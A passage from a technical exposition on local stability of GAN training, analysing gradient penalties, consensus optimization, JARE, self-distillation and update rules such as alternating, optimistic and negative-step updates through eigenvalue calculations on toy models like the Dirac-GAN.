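For narrow data, rotation stops when γ reaches about 1/(2s), which is 5 for s = 0.1. For s = 1, γ = 1 is more than enough. The discriminator wx² is nearly flat close to the center, so narrower data need a larger γ for the same relative effect.

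Kim and colleagues solved the Wasserstein version for data on [−1, 1] and found the eigenvalues

−2γE[x²] ± √(4γ²E[x²]² − 4/9),

with E[x²] averaged over the penalty points. Without a penalty they are ±0.67i. For R1 with γ = 1, E[x²] is 1/3 and both eigenvalues become exactly −2/3. The penalty fails in this example only if all its points sit at x = 0, where the slope of wx² is zero for every w.

### Penalizing scores or weights instead

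A penalty on the squared scores of real samples, (λ/2)E[D(x)²], also has its minimum at the equilibrium discriminator. It adds −λK_DD to the discriminator's block, which strengthens existing damping but adds none along the null directions of K_DD. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is identically zero, and in the segment example the eigenvalues across the segment stay at ±0.5i. In the quadratic example with s = 0.1, λ would have to be about 667 to match the damping of R1 with γ = 1.

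Weight decay, (λ/2)‖ψ‖², adds −λ to every diagonal entry of the discriminator's block, which damps every direction. Its gradient, λψ, vanishes only when all the weights are zero, so weight decay generally moves the equilibrium in deeper networks. A discriminator that is linear in its parameters avoids this problem because ψ = 0 already gives D = 0. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay and R1 are the same penalty.

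The smallest two-layer discriminator, D(x) = ψ₁ψ₂x, shows the problem with weight decay on the Dirac-GAN data. With weight decay, ψ₁ = ψ₂ = 0 is an equilibrium for every generator position θ. The linearized dynamics of the weights there have eigenvalues −λ ± f'(0)θ, so small weights decay to zero whenever |θ| < λ/f'(0). For the standard loss and λ = 0.1, the generator can stop anywhere within 0.2 of the data, because a discriminator with zero weights cannot detect the error. R1 on the same network penalizes the product ψ₁ψ₂. At a point where ψ₁ = 0 and ψ₂ is nonzero, it damps perturbations of ψ₁ at the rate γψ₂² and does not damp ψ₂.

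### Discriminators with many outputs

Some recent discriminators produce a separate score for each region of an image instead of a single number. The usual extension of R1 averages these scores and penalizes the slope of the average. Li and colleagues object that opposite slopes cancel in the average, so two outputs can both be steep without being penalized. Their alternative, Jacobian R1, penalizes the sum of the squared slopes of all the outputs. To reduce computation, they estimate this sum from a single random combination of the outputs.

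These penalties differ little in the linearization. In Li and colleagues' training, the generator's gradient averages the slopes of the outputs, each weighted by f'(−s), where s is that output's score. Near equilibrium all scores are close to 0 and all weights are close to f'(0), so the generator responds to the average slope, which the usual version of R1 damps. Farther away, the scores and therefore the weights differ, so opposite slopes no longer cancel. The case for Jacobian R1 thus rests mostly on behavior outside the region that theorem 4.1 describes.

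### Stable equilibria without a penalty

Thin data do not make every unpenalized equilibrium unstable. Mescheder and colleagues describe two kinds that attract nearby parameters.

In an energy solution, the discriminator is 0 on the data and its score rises in every direction that leads off them. The generator lowers the scores of its samples, so it moves stray samples back. The quadratic discriminator for the Dirac-GAN with ψ₁ > 0 is an example. In general, the generator's block of the Jacobian becomes

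−f'(0)·E[(∇θG)ᵀ(∇ₓ²D)(∇θG)],

where ∇ₓ²D is the matrix of second derivatives of D in x. This block provides the damping and passes it to the discriminator through the coupling, the reverse of what happens with R1. Two further conditions make this work. Any change to the discriminator that leaves the set of equilibria must produce a nonzero gradient for the generator, and any change to the generator that leaves it must push some samples off the data. A generator that merely redistributes its samples along the surface, producing too many of one kind of image, violates the latter condition.

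Energy solutions may explain why some GANs train well with an autoencoder as discriminator. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs a sample, and its reconstruction error is small on the data and larger elsewhere. Mescheder and colleagues also suggest that WGAN-GP may reach energy solutions on real data. When they trained small networks on points from a circle, WGAN-GP and unpenalized training both ended in energy solutions, while R1 and R2 led to discriminators that were 0 throughout a neighborhood of the circle. How fast an energy solution attracts depends on how evenly the score curves upwards. If it rises steeply in some directions and barely in others, the steep directions limit the step size and training converges slowly along the shallow ones.

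Kim and colleagues found that even a zero-centered penalty can lead to an energy solution. They combined the Dirac-GAN data with the discriminator D(x) = ψx², the Wasserstein loss and penalty points between the real and the generated sample. When θ = 0, every value of ψ gives an equilibrium. No trajectory that starts with θ ≠ 0 converges to ψ = 0, the discriminator that their theorem would require, and those that reach θ = 0 end with ψ positive. The theorem does not apply because D has zero slope at the data point for every ψ, so a small movement of the generator away from the data has no first-order effect on D's output.

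Whether a solution is full-rank depends on the discriminator's features. In a discriminator D(x) = ψ₁ᵀη(x), η(x) contains the outputs of the last hidden layer and ψ₁ contains the final weights. If ψ₁ = 0, the discriminator is 0 everywhere, and the block for ψ₁ is 2f''(0)E[ηηᵀ]. This block is negative definite if no nontrivial linear combination of the features is zero on all the data. The features must also detect every departure of the generator, as in theorem 4.1. The discriminator ψeˣ for the Dirac-GAN meets both conditions.

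Full rank is sufficient for stability but not necessary. If we add a constant to that example, so that D(x) = ψ₁eˣ + ψ₂, the combination eˣ − 1 is zero at the data point and the rank condition fails. Training is still stable, with eigenvalues −0.88 and −0.061 ± 0.37i, because the coupling to the generator keeps turning the null direction of K_DD into directions that the loss damps. The damping is weaker, however, since the real part of the complex pair was −0.25 before we added the constant.

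Mescheder and colleagues expect full-rank features that detect every wrong generator to be rare in practice, and harder to find than the penalized equilibria. They suggest that such features partly explain the success of batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals with statistics from the current batch. Huang and colleagues suggest that early GANs, which trained with normalization layers and without a penalty, may have reached full-rank solutions. The method in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* also trains without gradient penalties, but this does not show which kind of equilibrium it reaches. Nobody has established when either kind exists for high-dimensional data.

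### Where the theorem stops

Assumption I requires D to be exactly 0 in a neighborhood of the data, which the original theory does not require of the optimal discriminator. If the network uses analytic activations such as tanh, D must then give every possible image the same score, because an analytic function that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere.

Without this assumption, R1 and R2 can behave differently. In the Dirac-GAN with D(x) = ψ₁x² + ψ₂x and ψ₁ = −0.1, scores fall on both sides of the data and draw the generator away. With the standard loss, R1 gives local stability for γ between 0.1 and 2.5, and R2 gives it for every γ above 0.1. A strong R1 holds the slope near zero at the data point, but the slope is still nonzero at a generator slightly off the data. R2 penalizes the slope at the generator's position.

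The detection condition can fail because of the generator, even when the discriminator is not weak. Suppose the data are a single point at 0 and the generator outputs θz, where z is symmetric around 0. For small θ, the generated samples form a narrow blur around the data. To first order in θ, the contributions from z and −z cancel, so E[∇ψD(θz)] changes only in proportion to θ². Its derivative at θ = 0 is therefore zero for every smooth discriminator, and the theorem does not apply. The same holds for a generator that blurs a surface equally on both sides, though the theorem does cover samples that shift off the data together.

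*Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) reports a discrete form of this gap for the kernel discriminator described earlier. If several generated points share one real point and their total probability matches that point's probability, the linearization doesn't determine whether training converges, and any convergence is slower than exponential.

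Theorem 4.1 also assumes a generator that can reproduce the data exactly. If it cannot, the discriminator can usually still tell generated samples from real ones, and it keeps nonzero slopes on the data. The penalty's gradient is then nonzero at the original equilibrium, so adding the penalty shifts the equilibrium. R1 and R2 then also average over different distributions. Mescheder and colleagues and Kim and colleagues leave this case to future work. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* analyzes a version without a gradient penalty, in which a linear generator has the wrong variances or correlations and the discriminator is quadratic. If the generator underestimates the variation in the data, recovery of the data's structure can become unstable. Rotating one distribution relative to the other can also change stability, even if their variances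 stay fixed.

The theorem averages over the full data distribution, but real training uses a finite set of images. If we apply the theorem to that set, the generator that matches the data reproduces the training images. For a generator that produces new images, the theorem describes an idealized run with unlimited data. Finite data also weaken R1, because a powerful discriminator can memorize the real images and stay flat around them but steep elsewhere. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that links this memorization to exploding gradients on generated samples, and recommend adding R2 for that reason.

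The theorem also does not give the size of the region from which training converges. Kim and colleagues derive such a region only for the Dirac-GAN with the Wasserstein loss, and no comparable formula exists for deep networks. If the total weight of the penalty points is constant, the region is the whole plane. If the weight M varies with the parameters, training is guaranteed to converge from inside any circle around the equilibrium where 2M + ψ·∂M/∂ψ is nonnegative throughout.

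Outside this region, training may converge to the wrong equilibrium. In Becker and colleagues' model, with equally many real and generated points of equal probability, several generated points cannot settle stably on exactly the same real point, but they can settle near it. For a discriminator with bumps of width σ, the model has stable equilibria in which a group of generated points stays within a fixed multiple of σ of one real point, even though the group's combined probability exceeds that of the real point. When the bumps are narrow, this looks almost like complete mode collapse. Eigenvalues with negative real parts at such an equilibrium would confirm only that training stays there.

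## Penalties on gradients with respect to the parameters

R1 and R2 penalize ∇ₓD, the discriminator's gradient with respect to the sample. Other gradient penalties act on ∇θL and ∇ψL, the gradients with respect to the networks' parameters. These two gradients make up v, so they are zero at every equilibrium, and penalizing their squared length leaves every equilibrium in place. The main objection to penalizing v stems from the fact that, unlike R1, it does not favor equilibria at which the discriminator is flat on the data.

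### Consensus optimization

One could look for an equilibrium by minimizing ½‖v‖² alone. Mescheder and colleagues tried this while writing *The Numerics of GANs*, and it worked badly. At an equilibrium, the Jacobian of this procedure is −JᵀJ, which is negative definite whenever J is invertible. The procedure is therefore attracted to every such equilibrium, including those where the generator is at its worst.

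They kept the original dynamics instead and added (γ/2)‖v‖² to the losses of both networks, a method they call consensus optimization. The vector field becomes

w = v − γ(∇v)ᵀv,

where ∇v is the matrix of first derivatives of v. Differentiating w produces a term with (∇v)ᵀ∇v and a term with second derivatives of v multiplied by v. The latter is zero at an equilibrium, so the new Jacobian there is J − γJᵀJ.

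At a local Nash equilibrium, Lθθ has no negative eigenvalues and Lψψ has no positive ones. The mixed blocks cancel in uᵀJu, so uᵀJu ≤ 0 for every deviation u, and

uᵀ(J − γJᵀJ)u = uᵀJu − γ‖Ju‖² ≤ −γ‖Ju‖².

If J is invertible, Ju is nonzero for every nonzero u, so the new Jacobian is negative definite and all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. The proof does not depend on the support of the data, so it also covers data on thin sets. Mescheder and colleagues later noted that the proof extends to surfaces of equivalent equilibria, where J is not invertible.

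In the notation of the earlier block-matrix lemma, with coupling B and discriminator damping Q, the new Jacobian is

```
J − γJᵀJ = (  −γBᵀB        −Bᵀ + γBᵀQ     )
           ( B + γQB    −Q − γ(BBᵀ + Q²)  )
```

The generator now has a damping term of its own, −γBᵀB, whereas R1 leaves that block at zero.

Mescheder and colleagues also bound the ratio of imaginary to real part, which determines how many steps a rotating pair of eigenvalues needs. Let ρ be the smallest value of ‖Ju‖ over unit vectors, and let c be the smallest ratio of |u†(J + Jᵀ)u| to |u†(J − Jᵀ)u|, which compares damping with rotation. Their bound is

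|Im μ| / |Re μ| ≤ 1/(c + 2ρ²γ).

The proof relies on the unstated assumption that |u†(J − Jᵀ)u| is at most 1, which fails for the Dirac-GAN with the Wasserstein loss. In that case, c = 0 and ρ = 1, so the bound is 1/(2γ), but the actual ratio is 1/γ. Replacing 2ρ²γ with ρ²γ/s corrects the bound, where s is the largest factor by which B stretches a vector. The ratio still tends to zero as γ grows.

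For the Dirac-GAN, JᵀJ is f'(0)² times the identity, and the eigenvalues are

μ = −γf'(0)² ± i·f'(0).

The penalty makes the real parts of both eigenvalues more negative and leaves the imaginary parts unchanged. The parameters therefore rotate at the same angular speed for every γ, whereas a strong enough R1 penalty stops the rotation. The remaining rotation does little harm. With the standard loss and γ = 10, the parameters turn through only about 26 degrees while their distance from the equilibrium falls tenfold. The penalty also avoids the slow eigenvalue that a strong R1 penalty creates, because ½‖v‖² is close to f'(0)²(θ² + ψ²)/2 and pulls both parameters directly towards zero. A strong penalty requires a smaller step, however. The largest stable step, 8γ/(γ² + 4), peaks at 2 when γ = 2 and falls to 0.77 at γ = 10.

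### Unwanted attractors, noisy estimates and cost

Suppose the generator, which should minimize L, is at a maximum of L and is not coupled to the discriminator there. Its entry in J is some p > 0, so ordinary training moves away from the maximum. Consensus optimization changes the entry to p − γp², which is negative once γ exceeds 1/p, so the maximum becomes an attractor. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced the method that a large γ can stabilize bad stationary points in this way.

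The penalty can even create attractors where v is not zero. For example, the ordinary loss aθ + θ³/3 with a > 0 has no stationary point, because its derivative a + θ² is always positive. The derivative of the penalized loss is (a + θ²)(1 + 2γθ), so the penalized loss has a minimum at θ = −1/(2γ) for every positive γ. Descent stops there because decreasing θ further would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the original loss.

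Nie and Patel (2018), in *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics*, describe the same danger away from equilibria. If L curves downwards in the generator's parameters θ with second derivative −t², the penalty multiplies the generator's gradient by 1 − γt². When γt² exceeds 1, that part of the update raises L instead of lowering it. GAN objectives often curve downwards in θ, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, but this curvature shrinks near a good equilibrium, so the reversal is mainly a risk earlier in training.

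A smaller γ reduces the risk but also the damping. Mescheder and colleagues found the method less stable in deeper networks, which they attribute to gradients of very different sizes within one network. A single coefficient then penalizes some parameters far more than others.

Small batches cause a further difficulty. If v_n is the average of n independent gradient estimates, then

E[½‖v_n‖²] = ½‖v‖² + Var/(2n),

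where Var is the mean squared distance of a single estimate from v. The extra term favors parameters at which the gradients vary little from sample to sample, and these need not be the equilibrium parameters. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Mescheder and colleagues found that a batch of 64 was usually enough. An exact correction, which they credit to a blog post by Ferenc Huszár, subtracts the sample variance divided by 2n − 2. This is the same as taking half the average of the products vᵢ·vⱼ over pairs of different samples, so that no sample's noise multiplies itself.

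Finally, the update needs second derivatives of L, which add to the cost of each step much as the repeated differentiation in R1 does.

### A penalty on the generator's loss alone

Nagarajan and Kolter proposed a narrower penalty in the same year. The discriminator trains as before, and the generator minimizes

L + η‖∇ψL‖².

The generator thus looks for parameters at which the discriminator has little left to learn. Near the equilibrium, ∇ψL is Bg − Qd for deviations g and d of the generator and discriminator. Differentiating the penalty with respect to g gives the Jacobian

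```
J = ( −2ηBᵀB   −Bᵀ(I − 2ηQ) )
    (    B          −Q      )
```

They prove local exponential stability for η < 1/(2λmax(Q)), under the same assumptions as their theorem for training without the penalty. This condition keeps I − 2ηQ positive definite, so the coupling from discriminator to generator does not change sign in any direction. For the Wasserstein loss, Q is zero, and under similar assumptions training is locally exponentially stable for any positive η.

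The condition on η turns out to be stronger than necessary. Eliminating g from the two eigenvector equations leaves

(μ² + μ(Q + 2ηBBᵀ) + BBᵀ)d = 0.

A system with no generator damping and with discriminator damping Q + 2ηBBᵀ has the same equation. If Q is positive definite and B has full column rank, the block-matrix lemma applies to that system, and every eigenvalue has a negative real part for all η > 0. So a penalty on the generator's loss has the same effect on the eigenvalues as extra damping in the discriminator, which R1 also provides. But R1 damps every discriminator change that alters its slopes on the data, while the BBᵀ term damps only changes that affect the generator, in proportion to the square of the coupling.

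On the Dirac-GAN, the characteristic equation becomes μ² + 2ηf'(0)²μ + f'(0)² = 0, which is the equation for R1 with γ = 2ηf'(0)². Rotation therefore stops at η = 1/f'(0), which is 2 for the standard loss, and increasing η further slows convergence. In the example with uniform data on [−1, 1], the discriminator wx² and the Wasserstein loss, setting η = 0.5 moves the eigenvalues from ±0.67i to −0.22 ± 0.63i.

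Mescheder and colleagues suggest that this penalty may behave better than consensus optimization at stationary points that are not Nash equilibria. Results for two-parameter systems partly support this. The penalty leaves the determinant of J unchanged, so a stationary point where J has one positive and one negative eigenvalue stays unstable at every η. However, the penalty can still stabilize a maximum of the generator's objective if the coupling is strong enough to make the determinant positive.

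### Anticipating the discriminator

Nagarajan and Kolter say their penalty gives the generator "foresight" and relate it to the unrolled GAN from *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016). At each update, an unrolled GAN computes K discriminator steps ahead and evaluates L at the resulting parameters ψ_K. The generator takes a gradient step to reduce this value, and the discriminator then returns to ψ and takes one ordinary step.

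Because ψ_K depends on θ, the generator's gradient has two parts:

∂L/∂θ + (dψ_K/dθ)ᵀ ∂L/∂ψ_K.

The second part accounts for how the discriminator reacts to a change in the generator. Training with K discriminator steps per generator step uses only the first part. The second part is absent when K = 0. It also approaches zero as K goes to infinity, because ∂L/∂ψ_K is zero at the discriminator's optimum.

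For small trial steps of size a, ψ_K is about ψ + Ka∇ψL, and a first-order expansion gives

L(θ,ψ_K) ≈ L(θ,ψ) + Ka‖∇ψL‖².

This is Nagarajan and Kolter's loss with η = Ka. The two losses agree exactly on the Dirac-GAN with the Wasserstein loss, because ψ_K = ψ + Kaθ and the generator's loss becomes ψθ + Kaθ². The explicit penalty sets η directly, whereas unrolling needs many trial steps, or large ones, to reach a large η.

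### Rotation and conditioning together

A penalty that removes rotation can still leave training slow if some eigenvalues are much larger than others. Nie and Patel call this spread in size the conditioning factor, and they call a high ratio of imaginary to real part in the eigenvalues the phase factor. They argue that earlier penalties reduce the phase factor but worsen the conditioning factor.

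Their example has Gaussian data with variance σ² in each direction and mean m, a generator that shifts Gaussian noise of the same variance, and the linear discriminator D(x) = ψᵀx. With the standard loss, the eigenvalues in directions perpendicular to m are

(−σ² ± √(σ⁴ − 4))/4.

In the direction of m, σ² is replaced by σ² + ‖m‖², because the discriminator has no constant term and a mean far from zero makes its scores very sensitive to ψ. If the variance is small and the mean is large, training rotates in some directions and is badly conditioned in another.

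Nie and Patel's remedy, JARE (short for Jacobian regularization), penalizes each network for the other's gradient. The generator's loss gains (γ/2)‖∇ψL‖² and the discriminator's gains (γ/2)‖∇θL‖². Unlike in consensus optimization, neither network's loss includes the length of its own gradient, so the penalty does not multiply that gradient by a factor that could reverse it. The Jacobian is

```
J = ( −γBᵀB   −Bᵀ(I − γQ) )
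    (   B      −Q − γBBᵀ  )
```

JARE lacks the term γQ² that consensus optimization adds to the discriminator's block. The table shows this term's effect for σ² = 0.04, a mean at distance 4 from the origin, and γ = 10. "One network only" means that only one of JARE's two penalties applies; the eigenvalues are the same whichever one it is.

| Method | Eigenvalues perpendicular to the mean | Eigenvalues along the mean | Largest stable step | Steps per tenfold reduction at the best step |
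|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −0.01 ± 0.5i | −0.031 and −7.99 | 0.08 | about 11,500 |
| One network only | −0.10 and −2.42 | −0.024 and −10.5 | 0.19 | about 510 |
| Consensus optimization | −2.5 ± 0.49i | −0.040 and −656 | 0.003 | about 19,000 |
| JARE | −2.5 ± 0.45i | −0.52 and −12.5 | 0.16 | about 28 |

Consensus optimization nearly removes the rotation but needs more steps than training without a penalty, because Q is about 8 along the mean and the penalty squares it. The row for one network also applies to R1 with γ = 2.5, which adds the same damping here. R1 therefore removes the rotation in this example but slows convergence along the slowest eigenvalue's direction.

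Nie and Patel's proof that consensus optimization worsens the conditioning uses inequalities that hold for symmetric matrices, but the matrices here are not symmetric. Direct calculation confirms their conclusion for this example. The calculation also explains why the generator's error diverged in one of their simulations. With the mean at distance 6, the largest stable step size for consensus optimization is about 0.0006, and they used 0.001.

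The example is favorable to JARE, since subtracting the mean from the data would remove the conditioning problem without any penalty. For general GANs, Nie and Patel show that the eigenvalues approach −γ times those of BᵀB as γ grows, so training is well conditioned only if the coupling B is also well conditioned. The result also assumes that BᵀB and BBᵀ have the same eigenvalues, but only their nonzero eigenvalues are the same. If the discriminator has more parameters than the generator, some directions in its parameter space have no coupling, and the eigenvalues for those directions depend on Q and do not grow with γ. The largest stable step shrinks roughly as 1/γ, so a stronger penalty slows training in those directions.

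In their image experiments, JARE took less time per iteration than consensus optimization, but they still regard second derivatives as an obstacle to large-scale training. They suggest replacing the penalty with a prediction of the other player's next parameters. The generator's gradient would be computed using the discriminator's predicted parameters, ψ + (γ/2)∇ψL, and the discriminator's gradient using the generator's, θ − (γ/2)∇θL. If these predictions are treated as constants when computing the gradients, only first derivatives are needed. To first order, the resulting updates match those of JARE with half the penalty strength.

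### Penalizing distance from a moving average

*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, a paper from May 2026, adds damping without penalizing any gradient. It pulls the generator towards a moving average of its own parameters, which developers commonly keep anyway to produce the final images. Both versions of the generator turn the same noise into an image, and the active generator's loss includes a penalty on the difference between the two images.

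On the Dirac-GAN the penalty is (α/2)(θ − φ)², where φ is the moving average and α the strength. If φ follows θ at rate r and both networks learn at the same rate, the linearized dynamics are

dθ/dt = −f'(0)ψ − α(θ − φ),
dψ/dt = f'(0)θ,
dφ/dt = r(θ − φ).

In the order (θ, ψ, φ), the Jacobian is

```
J = (  −α    −f'(0)    α )
    ( f'(0)     0      0 )
    (   r       0     −r )
```

and its eigenvalues solve

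μ³ + (α + r)μ² + f'(0)²μ + r·f'(0)² = 0.

The Routh–Hurwitz test determines whether all roots have negative real parts without solving the equation. For a cubic μ³ + a₂μ² + a₁μ + a₀, it requires positive coefficients and a₂a₁ > a₀. The coefficients here are positive when r > 0 and α ≥ 0. The second condition is (α + r)f'(0)² > r·f'(0)², which reduces to α > 0. Any positive penalty therefore makes the equilibrium stable in continuous time, at any averaging speed.

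The speed of the average still matters. For a weak penalty, the real part of the rotating pair is about

−αf'(0)² / (2(f'(0)² + r²)).

For a slow average, the real part is close to −α/2, consistent with the earlier comparison with R1. An average that moves quickly stays close to the generator, so the penalty has little effect. With the standard loss and α = 0.2, the real part is about −0.095 at r = 0.1 but only −0.001 at r = 5.

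Too strong a penalty keeps the generator close to its previous parameters. At α = 10 and r = 0.1, the slow eigenvalues are −0.012 ± 0.048i, so training is slow and still rotates. Training with R1 at γ = 10 is also slow, but it does not rotate.

The one-dimensional analysis is only a guide to real networks, where the penalty compares images, usually through the features of a separate pretrained network. The paper measures image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. On a dataset of face photographs, self-distillation lowered the FID of ProjectedGAN, a convolutional model, from 3.90 to 3.15. Part of that gain may come from the pretrained features, since comparing pixels directly gave somewhat worse results. Those results were still usually better than without self-distillation. For StyleNAT,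 a transformer-based model, the FID on the same faces rose slightly, from 2.17 to 2.27.

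## Step size, update order and learning-rate ratio

The penalties change the Jacobian J, but the update rule also affects stability. With the same J, the parameters can spiral outwards, circle or converge, depending on how the discrete steps follow the vector field.

### Discretization drift

Near an equilibrium, one simultaneous step multiplies the deviation by I + hJ. A differential equation du/dt = Mu multiplies it by e^(hM) over the same stretch of time. The two agree if e^(hM) = I + hJ, and taking the logarithm gives

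M = J − (h/2)J² + (h²/3)J³ − …

To first order in h, training near the equilibrium therefore follows a flow with Jacobian J − (h/2)J² instead of J. Rosca and colleagues call this departure from the original equation "discretization drift". Away from the equilibrium, their corrected vector field is v − (h/2)(∇v)v.

The drift changes the real part of an eigenvalue −a + ib from −a to

−a + (h/2)(b² − a²).

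Rotation therefore pushes the parameters outwards. The Dirac-GAN has a = 0 and b = f'(0), so its eigenvalues gain a real part of h·f'(0)²/2, which produces the outward spiral calculated earlier.

The drift also has an interpretation in terms of losses. With equal step sizes, simultaneous training behaves as if the generator minimized

L + (h/4)‖∇θL‖² − (h/4)‖∇ψL‖²

and the discriminator maximized

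L − (h/4)‖∇ψL‖² + (h/4)‖∇θL‖².

Each network reduces its own gradient and increases the other's. The term that increases the discriminator's gradient is Nagarajan and Kolter's generator penalty with a negative coefficient, η = −h/4. Nie and Patel's JARE penalty with strength γ = h/2 exactly cancels both harmful terms, the ones that increase the other network's gradient.

Drift can make a stable equilibrium unstable. Rosca and colleagues demonstrate this with a weakly damped rotation and a step size of 0.2. Their printed equations have a sign error in one damping term, but the behavior they report is that of a system with eigenvalues −0.09 ± i. Drift moves the real part to about +0.009, and each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1.002.

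The first-order correction is reliable only for small steps. For a real eigenvalue −a, it gives −a − ha²/2, which is negative for every step size h and so implies stability, although training diverges once h exceeds 2/a. The correction explains the instability that rotation causes but not the overshooting that a very strong penalty causes.

Rosca and colleagues also tested the effect on CIFAR-10 images, using plain stochastic gradient descent so that momentum and adaptive step sizes would not hide the drift. With the original zero-sum loss, simultaneous updates gave much worse images than alternating ones. Adding penalties to cancel the harmful terms brought simultaneous training to the same peak score as Adam, though it needed more iterations and varied more between runs. The improvement held across a range of learning rates, but not at every one. With the non-saturating loss, the order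 of updates made little difference.

### Alternating updates

When the networks take turns, the second one responds to parameters that the first has already changed. Suppose the generator takes n_g steps on the Dirac-GAN and the discriminator then takes n_d. Mescheder and colleagues show that the multipliers for a full round solve

λ² − (2 − α²)λ + 1 = 0, with α = √(n_g·n_d)·h·f'(0).

The product of the roots is 1. Both roots lie on the unit circle for α ≤ 2, and one lies outside it for α > 2. With the standard loss and one discriminator step per generator step, the largest step size that keeps both roots on the circle is h = 4. Five discriminator steps per generator step lower this limit to about h = 1.8.

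For one step each, the linearized updates conserve the quantity

θ² + ψ² − h·f'(0)·θψ.

With alternating updates, the linearized system conserves a quadratic function of the parameters, whose level curves are ellipses when h·f'(0) is below 2. At h = 0.1 and f'(0) = 1/2, the longer axis is only about 2.5% longer than the shorter one, so the parameters follow almost the same circle as in continuous time. Mescheder and colleagues also observed stable cycles, and no sign of convergence, in the full system.

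The drift terms explain why the spiral disappears. With equal step sizes, alternation reverses the sign of the harmful term in the loss of whichever network moves second. If that is the generator, its loss gains +(h/4)‖∇ψL‖², which damps the rotation. The discriminator's harmful term remains, and on the Dirac-GAN the two effects cancel. The eigenvalues do not depend on which network moves first, because the matrix products AB and BA have the same eigenvalues.

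Alternating updates make even a weak gradient penalty effective. With R1, the generator's update has determinant 1 and the discriminator's has determinant 1 − hγ. While the multipliers are complex, their modulus is therefore √(1 − hγ), which is below 1 for every positive γ. Simultaneous updates converge only if γ > h·f'(0)². At h = 0.1 and γ = 0.03, just above that threshold, alternating updates reduce the distance to the equilibrium tenfold in about 1,530 rounds, compared with 9,200 simultaneous steps. The upper limit on γ with alternating updates is 2/h − h·f'(0)²/2, nearly the same as with simultaneous updates.

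### Optimistic updates

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proposed an update that uses the current gradient and the previous one:

(θ,ψ) ← (θ,ψ) + 2h·v_k − h·v_(k−1).

Here v_k is the vector field at step k. The update is an ordinary step along v_k + (v_k − v_(k−1)), a prediction of the next gradient that assumes the latest change will repeat.

Each eigenvalue μ of J now has two multipliers. Substituting a deviation proportional to λ^k gives

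λ² − (1 + 2hμ)λ + hμ = 0.

For μ = ib and hb ≤ 1/2, the roots are ihb + (1 ± √(1 − 4h²b²))/2, and the larger modulus is

√((1 + √(1 − 4h²b²))/2).

On the Dirac-GAN with h = 0.1, the larger root for optimistic training has modulus about 0.99875, compared with 1.00125 for simultaneous steps. The two values are almost equally far from 1 because, for small h, optimistic training follows J + (h/2)J² while simultaneous steps follow J − (h/2)J², so the drift has nearly the same size but the opposite sign.

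This damping is weak because it depends on the step size. At h = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 1,835 steps, as many as simultaneous training needs with an R1 penalty of only γ = 0.05. Increasing the optimistic step size speeds up convergence only until h ≈ 1, and the updates become unstable above h = 1/(√3·f'(0)) ≈ 1.15.

Optimism also combines poorly with a strong penalty. For a real eigenvalue −a, optimism reduces the largest stable step from 2/a to 2/(3a). At γ = 10, this limit falls from 0.2 to about 0.067 on the Dirac-GAN.

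Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the parameters themselves converge under optimistic gradient descent in games of the form θᵀAψ, whereas older results covered only their average over time. *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that this convergence is exponential when A is square and invertible. Daskalakis and colleagues also trained a Wasserstein GAN to learn the mean of a Gaussian. Optimistic training converged, while ordinary training cycled. Adding WGAN-GP's penalty, momentum or extra discriminator steps to ordinary training narrowed the cycle but didn't remove it.

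The extragradient method instead takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update from the starting point. Its multipliers are 1 + hμ + h²μ², so on the Dirac-GAN it contracts about as fast per step as optimism. Each step needs two gradient evaluations, however. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proved convergence of a generalized version for a class of problems that includes nonlinear ones.

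| Update rule, Dirac-GAN without a penalty | Modulus per step at h = 0.1 | Converges locally for |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.00125 | no h |
| Alternating | 1 | no h |
| Optimistic | 0.99875 | h < 1.15 |
| Extragradient | 0.99875 | h < 2 |
| Steps of opposite sign, swapped each time | 0.99875 | h < 2.83 |

### Negative step sizes

The last row of the table comes from *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025). For L = θψ with step sizes α and β for the two networks, one simultaneous update has determinant 1 + αβ. This is at least 1 if neither step size is negative, so no schedule of nonnegative steps can shrink every deviation from the equilibrium. Shugart and Altschuler show that convergence requires steps that vary over time, differ between the networks and are sometimes negative.

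In their simplest schedule, the generator steps forward by h while the discriminator steps backward by h, and the signs then swap. The first-order movements cancel over the pair, leaving a second-order movement. For any linear vector field, multiplying out the two updates gives

I − h²JᵀJ.

This equals one step of size h² for minimizing ½‖v‖² alone, so the schedule, like that method, can converge to bad equilibria. It also removes the first-order damping from R1, because the discriminator's forward and backward steps cancel that damping too.

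Shugart and Altschuler use another schedule for nonlinear problems. In each pair of steps, one randomly chosen network moves forward overall while the other moves back and forth. They show that this schedule approximates consensus optimization. Their convergence proofs cover convex-concave problems, a class that excludes most GANs even near the equilibrium.

### The ratio of learning rates

Many developers let the discriminator learn faster than the generator. If the generator's step size is h and the discriminator's is τh, the ratio τ multiplies the discriminator's rows of J. For the Dirac-GAN without a penalty this gives

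```
J = (    0      −f'(0) )
    ( τ·f'(0)      0   )
```

with eigenvalues ±i·f'(0)·√τ. The parameters follow an ellipse-like loop at a higher speed, and no ratio makes them converge.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proved in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* that GAN training converges if the generator's learning rate shrinks relative to the discriminator's. Their proof assumes that, for each fixed generator, the discriminator is attracted to a solution that varies smoothly with the generator's parameters. The Dirac-GAN has no such solution, because no finite slope is best when θ ≠ 0, so the theorem does not apply to it. Mescheder and colleagues point out this violation, and in their experiments separate time scales did not help.

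Heusel and colleagues suggest using weight decay to satisfy the assumption. On the Dirac-GAN, weight decay is equivalent to R1 and gives the discriminator a single best slope for each θ, which varies smoothly with θ.

Once R1 supplies damping, the ratio does affect the speed of convergence. The eigenvalues are

μ = −τγ/2 ± √(τ²γ²/4 − τf'(0)²),

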